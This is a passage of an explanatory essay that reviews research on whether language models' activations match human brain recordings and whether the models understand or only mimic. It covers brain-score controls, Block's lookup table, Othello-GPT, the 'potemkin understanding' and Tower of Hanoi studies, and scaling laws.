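Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, sets a much stricter standard. His test battery, L-PACT, requires a language model to pass four gates:

- Its activations must predict held-out recordings better than simple features of the text and better than deliberately meaningless controls.
- Its pattern of relations to different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern found between one brain recording and another.
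- Removing a supposed mechanism from its activations must harm the prediction of the matching brain responses in particular.
- Its score must come reasonably close to what one brain recording achieves in predicting another.

The controls included random numbers and the model's own activations shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. Jia applied the battery to three sets of MEG and electrode recordings. No model passed any gate, and controls could explain all 146 of the final results. A more lenient analysis, such as one that only required the model to beat the simple features, would have counted 196 successes in 414 comparisons.

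To check whether anything could pass the test, Jia ran it on cases where it should succeed. An artificial signal passed all four gates. In one dataset, recordings from different sessions resembled each other in the required way in 744 of 864 comparisons. In another, which used a podcast, even brain recordings did not pass overall when he compared them with each other, so a language model's failure on that dataset is not very informative.

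The first gate also requires a model to beat the best of several controls, and the best of several useless predictors can do fairly well by luck. More importantly, the raw correlation was above zero in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. Other studies regularly find positive correlations, which suggests that Jia's data or features were not sensitive enough to detect what language models usually predict. His results are a good argument for stricter controls, but they are weak evidence about whether language models align with brains, and he doesn't claim that they never can.

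### Training a model to lose the match

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed how well models predicted brain activity and measured what else changed, whereas all the studies above used models as they were. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

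Merlin and Toneva attached a second output to each model and trained it to predict brain activity from the model's activations. Normally, backpropagation would also change the model to make this prediction easier. They reversed the sign of the error signal where it entered the model, so the output kept learning to predict brain activity while the model changed to make this harder. They continued ordinary language training at the same time to preserve the model's ability to predict words.

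For comparison, they trained other models the same way but with the scans in scrambled order. This training caused the same disruption but should not have removed anything specific to the brain. Both kinds of model remained about equally good at predicting words in the stories.

Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 language tasks. The models trained to match brain activity less closely did worse overall, especially on tasks about meaning and grammar. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent across the other recordings, where training had reduced the match less. Models trained to match brain activity more closely improved on the tasks.

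Removing the models' match to brain activity harmed their performance on tasks about meaning. It should have done little harm if brain scores came only from two confounds, sentence length and position, so the models evidently lost something that mattered for language.

Merlin and Toneva go further and conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Their method can't fully support this. The tasks measured how well simple classifiers could extract linguistic properties from a model's activations. Activity in the brain's language regions depends on the meaning and grammar of what someone reads. If a model's activations obscure everything related to that activity, they will also obscure information about meaning and grammar. The classifiers would then do worse even if the brain and the model had nothing in common except this information.

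### When brains have to predict the network

If two systems work in the same way, each should predict the other. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested this for vision, not language, by comparing image-recognition networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps them recognise objects. The images included 1,320 pictures of objects such as bears, chairs and planes against various backgrounds, and 300 drawings and other stylised versions (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026).

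The networks explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons' responses could not predict many of the networks' units. Suppose, for example, that a network has one unit for an object's shape and an unrelated unit for its texture, and that the recorded neurons respond only to shape. The network can predict the neurons perfectly, even though they cannot predict its texture unit. A standard brain score would be perfect and would not reveal the texture unit.

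In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar checked whether too few neurons had been recorded to predict a large network. They used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, and the predictions worked about equally well in both directions, which suggests that the number of neurons was not the problem. Muzellec and Kar also report that the network units the neurons could predict were better than other units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart.

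Training can change the asymmetry. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained image networks with an extra penalty that controlled how they spread information over dimensions. In many networks, and in visual cortex, the variance along the i-th most important dimension is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. If α is 1, the second dimension has half the variance of the first; if α is 1.5, it has about a third. A higher α therefore means that information is concentrated in fewer dimensions. Neurons explained 29 per cent of the variance in the units of the networks with the highest α, up from 12 per cent without the penalty, but these networks were worse at predicting the neurons.

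These results may not hold for language models, but a language model could have a high brain score even if a large part of it had no counterpart in the brain. To run the reverse test on language, researchers would need to measure how well one person's recordings predict another's, as Muzellec and Kar did for monkeys.

Other studies of vision challenge the inference that a network that predicts brain activity well must compute in a similar way to the brain. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with very different designs and found that, after training, they predicted activity in most visual areas nearly equally well. The exception was V1, the first area of visual cortex, where networks with built-in properties of real V1 neurons did significantly better. Brain scores can therefore favour the right mechanism, but often they can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

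Part of the reason is that the fitted map can predict a brain response by combining network units that don't respond in a similar way. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and some networks have units with similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the corresponding brain regions.

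Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that best fits a set of judgements is the one that produced them. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements and repeated the fitting on those. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the judgements.

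A better test would use material for which rival models predict different human responses, because ordinary photographs and stories may never distinguish two models that work in very different ways. In an interview with Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes creating images of this kind. Researchers can then show the images to people and see which model's predictions were closest.

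### Prediction and explanation

The dispute has become more urgent because companies and universities are now training networks directly on brain recordings. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in this approach, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body as well. The second question also applies to language models trained on text, which have no body.

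Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University think accurate prediction is not enough. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Pavlick says, "You can’t explain one black box with another black box". Researchers who use a language model to predict the brain still understand neither the model nor the brain.

Defenders of prediction reply that understandable models have a poor record. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists cases in which researchers chose features they could interpret mathematically, but the features predicted large-scale neural activity poorly. An explanation that gets most of the activity wrong is probably missing something important. Researchers can also use accurate models to test interventions before trying them on a brain, or to design stimuli that make particular neurons respond strongly.

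Both sides can be right, because accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and it takes an intervention to tell a cause from a correlation. The Transmitter's *Trading places* therefore argues that methods based purely on prediction, such as brain scores, can't replace causal explanation.

Pavlick's objection is also weaker if researchers can interpret the language model's activations. Lepori and colleagues replaced these activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, which people can often label, and added surprisal as a separate predictor. The features predicted voxel activity about as well as the original activations. On average, the prediction for each voxel used 18 of the roughly 32,000 features.

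Some voxels responded to how hard a sentence was to process, and surprisal alone predicted their responses as well as the full set of features did. Others responded to content, including a previously uncharacterised group that responded to sentences about people. Brain responses depended mostly on the most general features, which the autoencoder uses for a first rough reconstruction of the activations. Lepori and colleagues see this as a deeper correspondence than a brain score alone implies, because the brain could have matched only minor details of the model.

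This is more informative than a single score because it shows what the model and the voxel have in common. But two of the frequently chosen features just reflected the number of tokens in a sentence, the same confound that Feghhi and colleagues had found. The results also show only what information a voxel's activity carries, not how its neurons compute anything.

### Similar content from a shared world

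Language models may predict brain activity without working like brains. Both have to distinguish "dog" from "cat", and either of those from "Tuesday", and a linear map may need little more than that to connect them. Similarly, travel times in a railway timetable and distances in a road atlas predict each other fairly well because both reflect the same geography, even though a timetable doesn't work like an atlas.

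In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One explanation is that the networks all recover the same statistical structure of the world. If so, their representations should also become more like the brain's, whether or not the networks share any of its mechanisms.

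Measuring this convergence is difficult because some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for this that Fabian Gröger and colleagues published in 2026. After the correction, networks no longer converged much in their overall geometry, but the items nearest to a given item still overlapped across networks. To measure this overlap, researchers might take the five nearest neighbours of "dog" in each of two networks. If two of the five are the same, the score for "dog" is 0.4.

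Waehner and colleagues extended the test to 14 networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG). They used recordings of six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. The networks that captured more about the state of the brain were more similar to networks from other families. Their overall geometry was also closer to that of language models given descriptions of the scenes, but their local agreement with those models was not consistently higher. Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite for vision and language.

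Time was again a confound in one comparison between EEG networks and a vision model. Larger EEG networks were more similar to the vision model, but similarity also rose with size when Waehner and colleagues shifted one signal in time so that it no longer matched the other. With six people and one television series, the case for convergence between brains and language models is still thin.

The clearest support for the timetable comparison comes from research that included macaques. Researchers gave language models only the captions of photographs and used the models' activations to predict activity in the visual cortex of people and macaques who had seen the photographs. The preliminary results were very similar in the two species. Macaques have no language, so the models can't have predicted their brain activity by sharing a mechanism for processing language. It seems to be enough for prediction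 that the caption and the photograph have content in common, such as a dog and a beach.

This explanation also fits the evidence from language, including the success of static word vectors in three languages and the harm that Merlin and Toneva's training did. It fits less well with the difference between the two sides of the brain, unless the left side simply carries more information about grammar. It makes a shared mechanism unnecessary for explaining the scores, but doesn't rule one out.

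Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may represent similar things but probably learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms. They compared the error signals that train an image network with brain recordings. The order and location of the brain activity that matched these signals weren't what one would expect if the brain used a biologically plausible form of backpropagation.

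Researchers would have to disrupt both brains and language models and compare the effects to find a shared mechanism for language. If both used the same intermediate step to identify who did what in a sentence, disrupting that step should cause the same errors in both. Interpretability researchers can already disrupt individual steps in a language model. The nearest equivalents in people are brain stimulation and the effects of injury, which are much less precise.

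## Intelligence and mimicry: how to tell them apart

People who doubt that language models are intelligent often say the models only imitate intelligence. A good match between a model and brain recordings can't refute this claim. Good conversation might, depending on what intelligence is. At least three notions of intelligence are in use, and a model that is a mere mimic under one can be intelligent under another.

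### Behaviour, process and efficiency

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing didn't offer this as a definition, and he accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. But the game suggests a behavioural view of intelligence, in which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone asks.

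The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that whether a response is intelligent depends on the processing that produced it, so behaviour alone is not enough to judge by. A student who copied the answers to an exam can hand in the same pages as one who worked them out.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a third notion of intelligence, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills given its built-in knowledge and the amount of its experience. Developers can train a system to almost any level of skill at chess with enough practice games, but that system may be unable to learn anything else.

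| Notion | An intelligent system | A mere mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Responds sensibly to anything people ask | Gives itself away under longer or harder questioning |
| Process | Gets its responses from the right kind of processing | Gets the same responses some other way |
| Efficiency | Masters new tasks from little experience | Performs only the tasks it had extensive preparation for |

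A perfect mimic is impossible under the behavioural notion, since any system that always behaves intelligently is intelligent by definition. Block's notion allows for a perfect mimic, and one has to look inside the system to detect it. To apply Chollet's notion, one also has to know what the system learned from. A pocket calculator shows how much the three notions can differ. It really does add, so its process is the right one for sums, but it can't hold a conversation or learn.

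### Block's lookup table

Block's argument rests on an imaginary machine. A team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any test of that length, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

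Such a table would be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible exchanges of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most possible conversations are gibberish, which programmers listing them would leave out. A good language model's loss of about 1.7 nats per token corresponds to a choice among roughly 5.5 equally likely tokens at each step. At that rate, there are about 10⁷⁴ (5.5¹⁰⁰) possible conversations of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. That is more than the number of atoms in the Milky Way, though fewer than the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe.

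Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He needed only to show that it is conceivable, because a definition of intelligence has to hold for conceivable cases too. His argument is a strong objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a much weaker one to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence, since a real machine that gives sensible answers to arbitrary questions can't be working the way Block's does.

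A training text of 22 trillion tokens contains at most 2.2 × 10¹³ different stretches of 100 tokens, a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. A language model that can handle a new conversation must therefore also have something more compact than a list.

But a more compact system isn't necessarily more intelligent. A sentence template with four gaps, and 10,000 words to choose from for each, covers 10¹⁶ sentences with 40,000 stored words, and nobody would say it understands any of them. Counts of which words tend to follow which are another kind of compression. The size of the table rules out pure memorisation of conversations, but it doesn't show whether a model uses templates, thought or something in between.

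### Conforming to a rule

To apply the notion of process, we can draw on a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies, which Budding (2025) uses in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever happens inside. It has explicit knowledge of the rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as an old-fashioned expert system does. Tacit knowledge lies between these. A system has it if nothing inside states the rule, but the rule describes an internal structure that causes the outputs.

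A network's behaviour can fit several rules at once, so fitting a rule is weak evidence that the network uses it. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing it on a cat with folded ears would help show which rule it uses. Sometimes the network uses a rule that nobody thought of. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses well until researchers found that it was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training and test data.

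If a model has tacit knowledge of a fact, changing that knowledge should also change what the model writes about related facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had only stored a sentence about the tower's location, the edit would have changed only that sentence. Budding takes results like this as preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge of facts.

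### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who are computational linguists, gave an argument in 2020 that no amount of text could produce understanding. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form (the sounds or marks) and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
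3. Nobody can learn the relation from form alone.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

They supported the claim about learning with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and answer A in B's place. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful answer.

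The octopus argument has failed as a prediction about language models. Assistants now give sensible advice about bears because they were trained on the great deal people have written about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had overheard only two islanders. But the argument was about meaning, and someone who accepts it can still say that the advice is a better imitation.

The claim that models learn from form alone was fair for the models of 2020 but no longer describes most assistants. Many learn from images as well as text, and reinforcement learning can reward them for writing a program that gives the right result when it runs. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its data included links to the world, so their argument doesn't fully apply to current assistants.

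Philosophers have also questioned what a speaker needs to refer to something. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" are connected to him only through a chain of other people's words, and many who talk about elms couldn't identify one. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that a language model's words might refer in the same way, by belonging to a linguistic practice already connected to the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires direct contact. It is less clear that it helps with intentions, since a parrot that says "Aristotle" doesn't belong to that practice, and one can ask why a model does.

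Others deny that meaning is mainly about the outside world. On one long-standing view, understanding "bachelor" means knowing how it connects with "man" and "unmarried", and text is full of such connections. A person who knew only these connections would still be missing something about "red" or "stick", but perhaps not much about "prime number" or "contract".

### The parrot

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a related charge in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". Most of their paper concerns the money and energy that large models require and the biases in their training text, but they also argue briefly that the models don't understand language. When people communicate, they argue, the speaker intends something and has an idea of what the listener knows. A language model's training includes no intentions and no model of the world or the reader's mind.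 They conclude that the model only recombines word sequences according to their probabilities, and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they can't help treating fluent text as if someone meant it.

The remark about readers is plausible and explains why people are poor judges of this question. The weak step is inferring what the model contains from what the training includes. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced eyes. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, think arguments from the simplicity of the training objective rest on a misconception about optimisation.

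This reply removes a reason to deny that models represent the world, but it isn't a reason to believe that they do. Nobody could tell from the horse classifier's objective what the classifier would learn either, and it learned to spot watermarks.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz try to settle the matter with evidence from inside the models. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what gets connected.

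Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. The evidence cited for it includes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for eyes. The eyes feature is active for the word for eyes in several languages, for the colon in the typed face ":)" and for code that draws eyes.

State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them, and at its best tracks changes. The main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A single move can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a square. The model still produced legal moves almost always, even in games that followed an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games.

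Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the model's activations. Simple linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, while more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. A complex probe, however, might compute the board state itself instead of finding it in the activations. Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that linear probes succeed almost perfectly when trained to classify squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When the researchers changed the activations for a square, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

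Like the octopus, the model had only form to learn from, yet it recovered the structure of what the form was about. A critic can still say that the structure alone doesn't make it a representation of a board, since a different game with the same pattern of moves would produce the same activations. Othello is also a small, closed world with complete information, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge.

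Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The main example is the small network that first memorised sums on a 113-hour clock and later learned to add by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, because the rule was fixed once training ended. A network with fluid understanding would find a new rule during use, an ability close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

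There is less evidence for the higher levels of this hierarchy. Researchers found the bridge feature in a commercial model, but Othello-GPT and the adding network each learned a single task. These two networks show what training on prediction can produce, but researchers have to examine a large model to find out what that model learned.

### Many mechanisms at once

Large models are less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of memorised text, shallow shortcuts and more general mechanisms that all contribute to an answer at once. They compare the model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

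Even Othello-GPT combines a representation of the board with narrow shortcuts. Some of its rules update certain squares only when someone plays A4 with particular neighbours occupied, and some of its neurons track how late in the game it is and favour edge squares accordingly. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on its representation of the board and more on such shortcuts.

In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate some of these mechanisms. Small changes to some weights raise the loss on many different inputs, while changes to others raise it on only a few. When the researchers removed the components that mattered for only a few inputs, the models largely lost the ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. The models mostly kept the ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a supplied passage.

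Other mechanisms in a model can also outweigh one that works correctly. Researchers found a circuit that handles the form of a syllogism correctly, whatever the syllogism is about. Yet models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how believable the statements are. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think they differ from models because they can notice the conflict and override the shortcut, and because they look for a few principles to replace many special cases.

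### Is adding by partial rules understanding?

Addition is a useful test for this framework. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path supplied the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size, but neither gave the full answer on its own.

If a model had only these two paths, it would get the right answer when its estimate was off by less than 5, but an estimate off by 6 would make the answer wrong by exactly ten. Someone who forgets to carry also gets an answer that is wrong by ten, but it is always too low, and it only happens when there is something to carry. The two-path model could turn 41 + 38 into 69 or 89, although that sum has no carry, so even rare mistakes would reveal that it wasn't carrying digits the way a person does.

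Longer sums would be harder for the model. If two numbers add up to about half a million, its estimate of the sum would have to be accurate to one part in 100,000. An exact rule for the last two digits would let the estimate be off by up to 49, and Claude appears to have a path of this kind. But each extra digit needs more rules, whereas the shopper with her pencil uses the same 200 cases for sums of any length.

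Several partial calculations can together amount to a principle. The clock-adding network combines five waves, and Beckmann and Queloz use it both as their best case of principled understanding and as a glimpse of the motley mix. Each wave gives the right answer the top score for all 12,769 sums, whereas the parts of Claude's method fit together less securely because one of them is only an estimate.

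"Mimicry" is a poor word for what Claude does here, since it calculates the sum from the two numbers and doesn't need to have seen them together. Saying that it "understands addition" overstates its ability if that means having one rule that covers every case. We can't tell whether the partial rules count as intelligent on Block's notion, because his toaster example doesn't establish how general a process has to be.

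### Good definitions and bad examples

If a model's understanding is patchy, its behaviour should be patchy in ways that human behaviour is not. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for such patterns, which they named after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and every example wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if people can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model that passes the keystone and then misuses the concept has "potemkin understanding", and exams written for people don't show that it understands.

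They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then tested whether it could use them:

| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
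| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes or stops being an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first reported rate, so that guessing, which would be right half the time, scores 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The scaling is defensible, but a rate of 0.55 can be misread as more wrong answers than right ones, when it means that 27.5% of answers were wrong.

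The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly said that its own line didn't rhyme. People would find that odd, but a language model reads and writes tokens without any sound, so it may lack information about sounds rather than the idea of a rhyme scheme.

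Two further tests had the models judge their own output. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. The average incoherence score was 0.22, meaning that about 11 per cent of the judgements conflicted. In the other, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The rate in this test was 0.62, or about 31 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model can also miss mistakes when grading.

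The two self-tests don't seem to measure the same thing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent models, with scores of 0.64 and 0.61, but they had two of the three lowest rates on the other test. Gemini 2.0 scored only 0.09 for incoherence but had the worst rate on the other test, 0.86. The study is good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do, but it is little evidence of a single underlying defect.

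### Puzzles that get longer

In the same month, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a test of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team used four puzzles whose length they could control. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

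The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy fell towards zero with eight or more. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed at some size on every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less working, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. They also failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves.

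Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, raised three main objections:

- Some of the river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, yet the models got no credit for failing to do so. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.
- The longest towers needed more text than the models could produce, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
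- When asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues accept part of this. Their revised version drops the impossible crossings and towers of more than 12 disks. They point out that the collapse comes well before the length limit, and that with eight disks the first wrong move is typically around move 40. A decision to stop early can't explain an illegal move. They also reply that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little.

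Some of the collapse may come from small errors adding up over more moves. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 31 moves in 73 per cent of attempts, 255 moves in 8 per cent and 1,023 moves almost never. Complete solutions would become much rarer as the tower grows, even if accuracy on each move stayed the same. But a constant error rate can't explain all of the collapse, because it would not depend on the size of the tower, and Claude's first mistake came around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. It also doesn't explain the results on the short river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few examples of that puzzle, which would make familiarity matter more than difficulty.

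The most informative result for Block's question is that including the method in the prompt made no difference. A system that was executing the method should have done better when given it, unless it already knew the method and had trouble carrying it out. Many people would also lose their place in a list of 255 moves, but the study didn't test human participants.

### The same weakness in newer models

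The models in both studies are now old. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) runs a related test on much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, using random logical formulas that they can't have seen before.

Each formula is a chain of terms. A term has its own on-off switch and three other bits, and when all four are 1, it flips the result between 0 and 1. The model receives the first terms of the chain and 32 rows of data, and has to work out which three bits the next term uses. Suppose that in one row the result is 1 and two of the known terms flip it. Those two flips cancel, so the next term must have produced the 1, and all three of its bits must be 1 in that row. Comparing several such rows reveals which bits they are. A longer chain requires the same reasoning with more flips to cancel.

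| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts. The newer models' accuracy still collapses when they work unaided, but recovers almost completely when they can write and run a program. The recovery depends on running the program. Koplow and colleagues let two small models solve one step with a program, then gave them the next step with the program still visible but no way to run it, and the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero.

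With 255 known terms, about 127 are switched on in each row, so checking all 32 rows takes some 4,000 steps. An error rate of one step in a thousand would leave less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. The collapse is stronger evidence of trouble with long, exact calculation than of a failure to understand the problem, and the models' programs suggest that they do understand it. Shojaee and colleagues would object that a system can use tools without comprehension, and they cite the Chinese room. That objection has some force when the program is a textbook exercise, but less here, because the models had to work out from an unfamiliar problem what the program should do.

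By Turing's notion of intelligence, it hardly matters whether the assistant calculates in its weights or with a tool, as long as the answers are good. But when it uses a tool, its neural network can explain only part of the process, because the calculation runs in an ordinary program outside the network.

### What failures under altered wording show

Psychologists use stories to test whether children can track other people's beliefs. For example, a girl finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, and the child has to say what the girl thinks is in it. GPT-4 did well on published tests of this kind, although the stochastic-parrots argument implies that language models have no idea of anyone's state of mind. Those tests were probably in its training data, so Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new ones. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

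In one test of whether a model can track other people's beliefs, a girl finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so the correct answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the test by making the bag transparent. The girl could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that the model probably did not understand other minds.

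The failure does show that the model's answers to the original story didn't come from a process that works in every case. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the model conforms to the general rule, but it doesn't show which process the model used instead. The model may have recognised the familiar story and given the familiar answer. Or it may have tracked beliefs well enough but failed to infer that people can see into a transparent bag, which is so obvious to sighted people that they seldom write it down.

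Further changes to the wording can help tell these explanations apart. A model that is repeating a familiar answer should keep giving it even when the story adds that the girl can see the popcorn, whereas a model that only missed an inference should then answer correctly. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues tried this in 2025, and many of the errors disappeared. A gap in the model's knowledge of the physical world better explains those errors. The remaining errors may have had a different cause.

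A model may contain a mechanism that handles the transparent bag correctly but is overridden by others, as happened with the syllogism about apples. New wordings can't easily test for this, because the model's answers would look the same if the mechanism were missing. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to suppress the competing mechanisms inside the model and see whether it then answers correctly.

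## What larger models show about intelligence

Tests of a single model go out of date quickly, so some researchers study the trend across models. Since 2018, developers have made transformers more than a thousand times larger without changing their basic design, and the models have gained one ability after another. Some people conclude that intelligence requires little more than a large enough network, while others conclude that larger models are just better at imitation.

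### A formula for the loss

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited model and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and chose the five constants that best fitted the results, since no theory supplies them: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

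Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.34 is then about 4,870 and D^0.28 about 2,520, so

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 ≈ 1.94

The same constants predict what more resources would bring:

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
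| Ten times the weights | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 | 15.1% |
| Ten times the tokens | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| Ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 16.3% |

The last row takes about 100 times as much computation as the first, because training needs roughly 6ND operations.

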